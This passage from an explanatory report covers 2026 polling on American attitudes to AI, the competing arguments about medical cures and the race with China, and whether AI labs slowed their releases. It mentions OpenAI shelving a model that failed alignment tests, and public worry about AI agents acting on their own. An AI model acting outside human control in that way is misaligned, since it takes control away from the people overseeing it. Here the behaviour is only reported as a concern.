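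The polls show that many people accept the promise and still want to go slower. CBS found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried about jobs. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar mixture from a poll of 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. People were more pessimistic about their daily lives, where 53% in the Quinnipiac poll thought AI would do more harm than good and 34% thought the opposite.

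The public's fears are also broader than Amodei's case for pacing. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Ortutay and Sanders write that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A Minnesota truck driver they interviewed expected self-driving trucks to take his job. Embedded evaluators would not protect it, since even a perfectly safe truck would replace him.

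Company leaders are poorly placed to use this support. About three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in them. Yet in Politico's poll only 26% thought the leaders' warnings about human extinction were a marketing stunt. Many people therefore seem to believe the warnings even though they don't trust the leaders.

### Lost benefits or a lost lead

In Washington, the fear of losing the lead to China carries more weight than the fear of losing cures. Trump cited China when he opposed a slowdown, and he accepted guardrails on the condition that the United States keep its lead. Amodei, who has written more about cures than any other head of an AI company, puts authoritarian states first among his reasons for rejecting a pause.

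Public opinion is less clear. In the AP-NORC poll, about half of adults called promoting innovation a high priority and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China, both far below the share who said so of human control. But opinion split when Politico's pollsters asked about falling behind. In a July Pew survey, more than a third of Americans thought China was already ahead (Seth, 2026, *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*). A warning about losing the lead must sound odd to those people, though they may be even more eager to move fast.

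The two arguments do not fit together very well. A politician who uses both is promising cures that countries can share in order to justify a contest over military power or markets that the winner can keep.

The promise of cures seems to matter most in ruling out a complete stop. Amodei lists AI's benefits among his reasons for rejecting a pause, but he still asked for a slower pace. Anyone proposing to give up AI altogether would have to explain to patients why they should go without those cures, whereas a slower pace would mean waiting a year or two for them.

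### What had slowed by December

OpenAI provided the clearest example of restraint. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved the model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Giving up a launch in the middle of a close race was a real sacrifice, but the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

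Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then. Amodei describes this and the company's other voluntary measures as first steps and hopes to formalise them. On 9 November Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI. The previous record was 169. According to the research group Epoch AI, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the new model added roughly four months' worth of progress. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched its score about a week later.

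The index would not yet show a slowdown that began in September, because companies plan and train their models months before they release them. Evidence of a slowdown would have to come from inside the companies, where the evaluators had only just started work. Amodei's proposed legal speed limits were still an outline, and the industry had no common limit on how quickly its models could improve.
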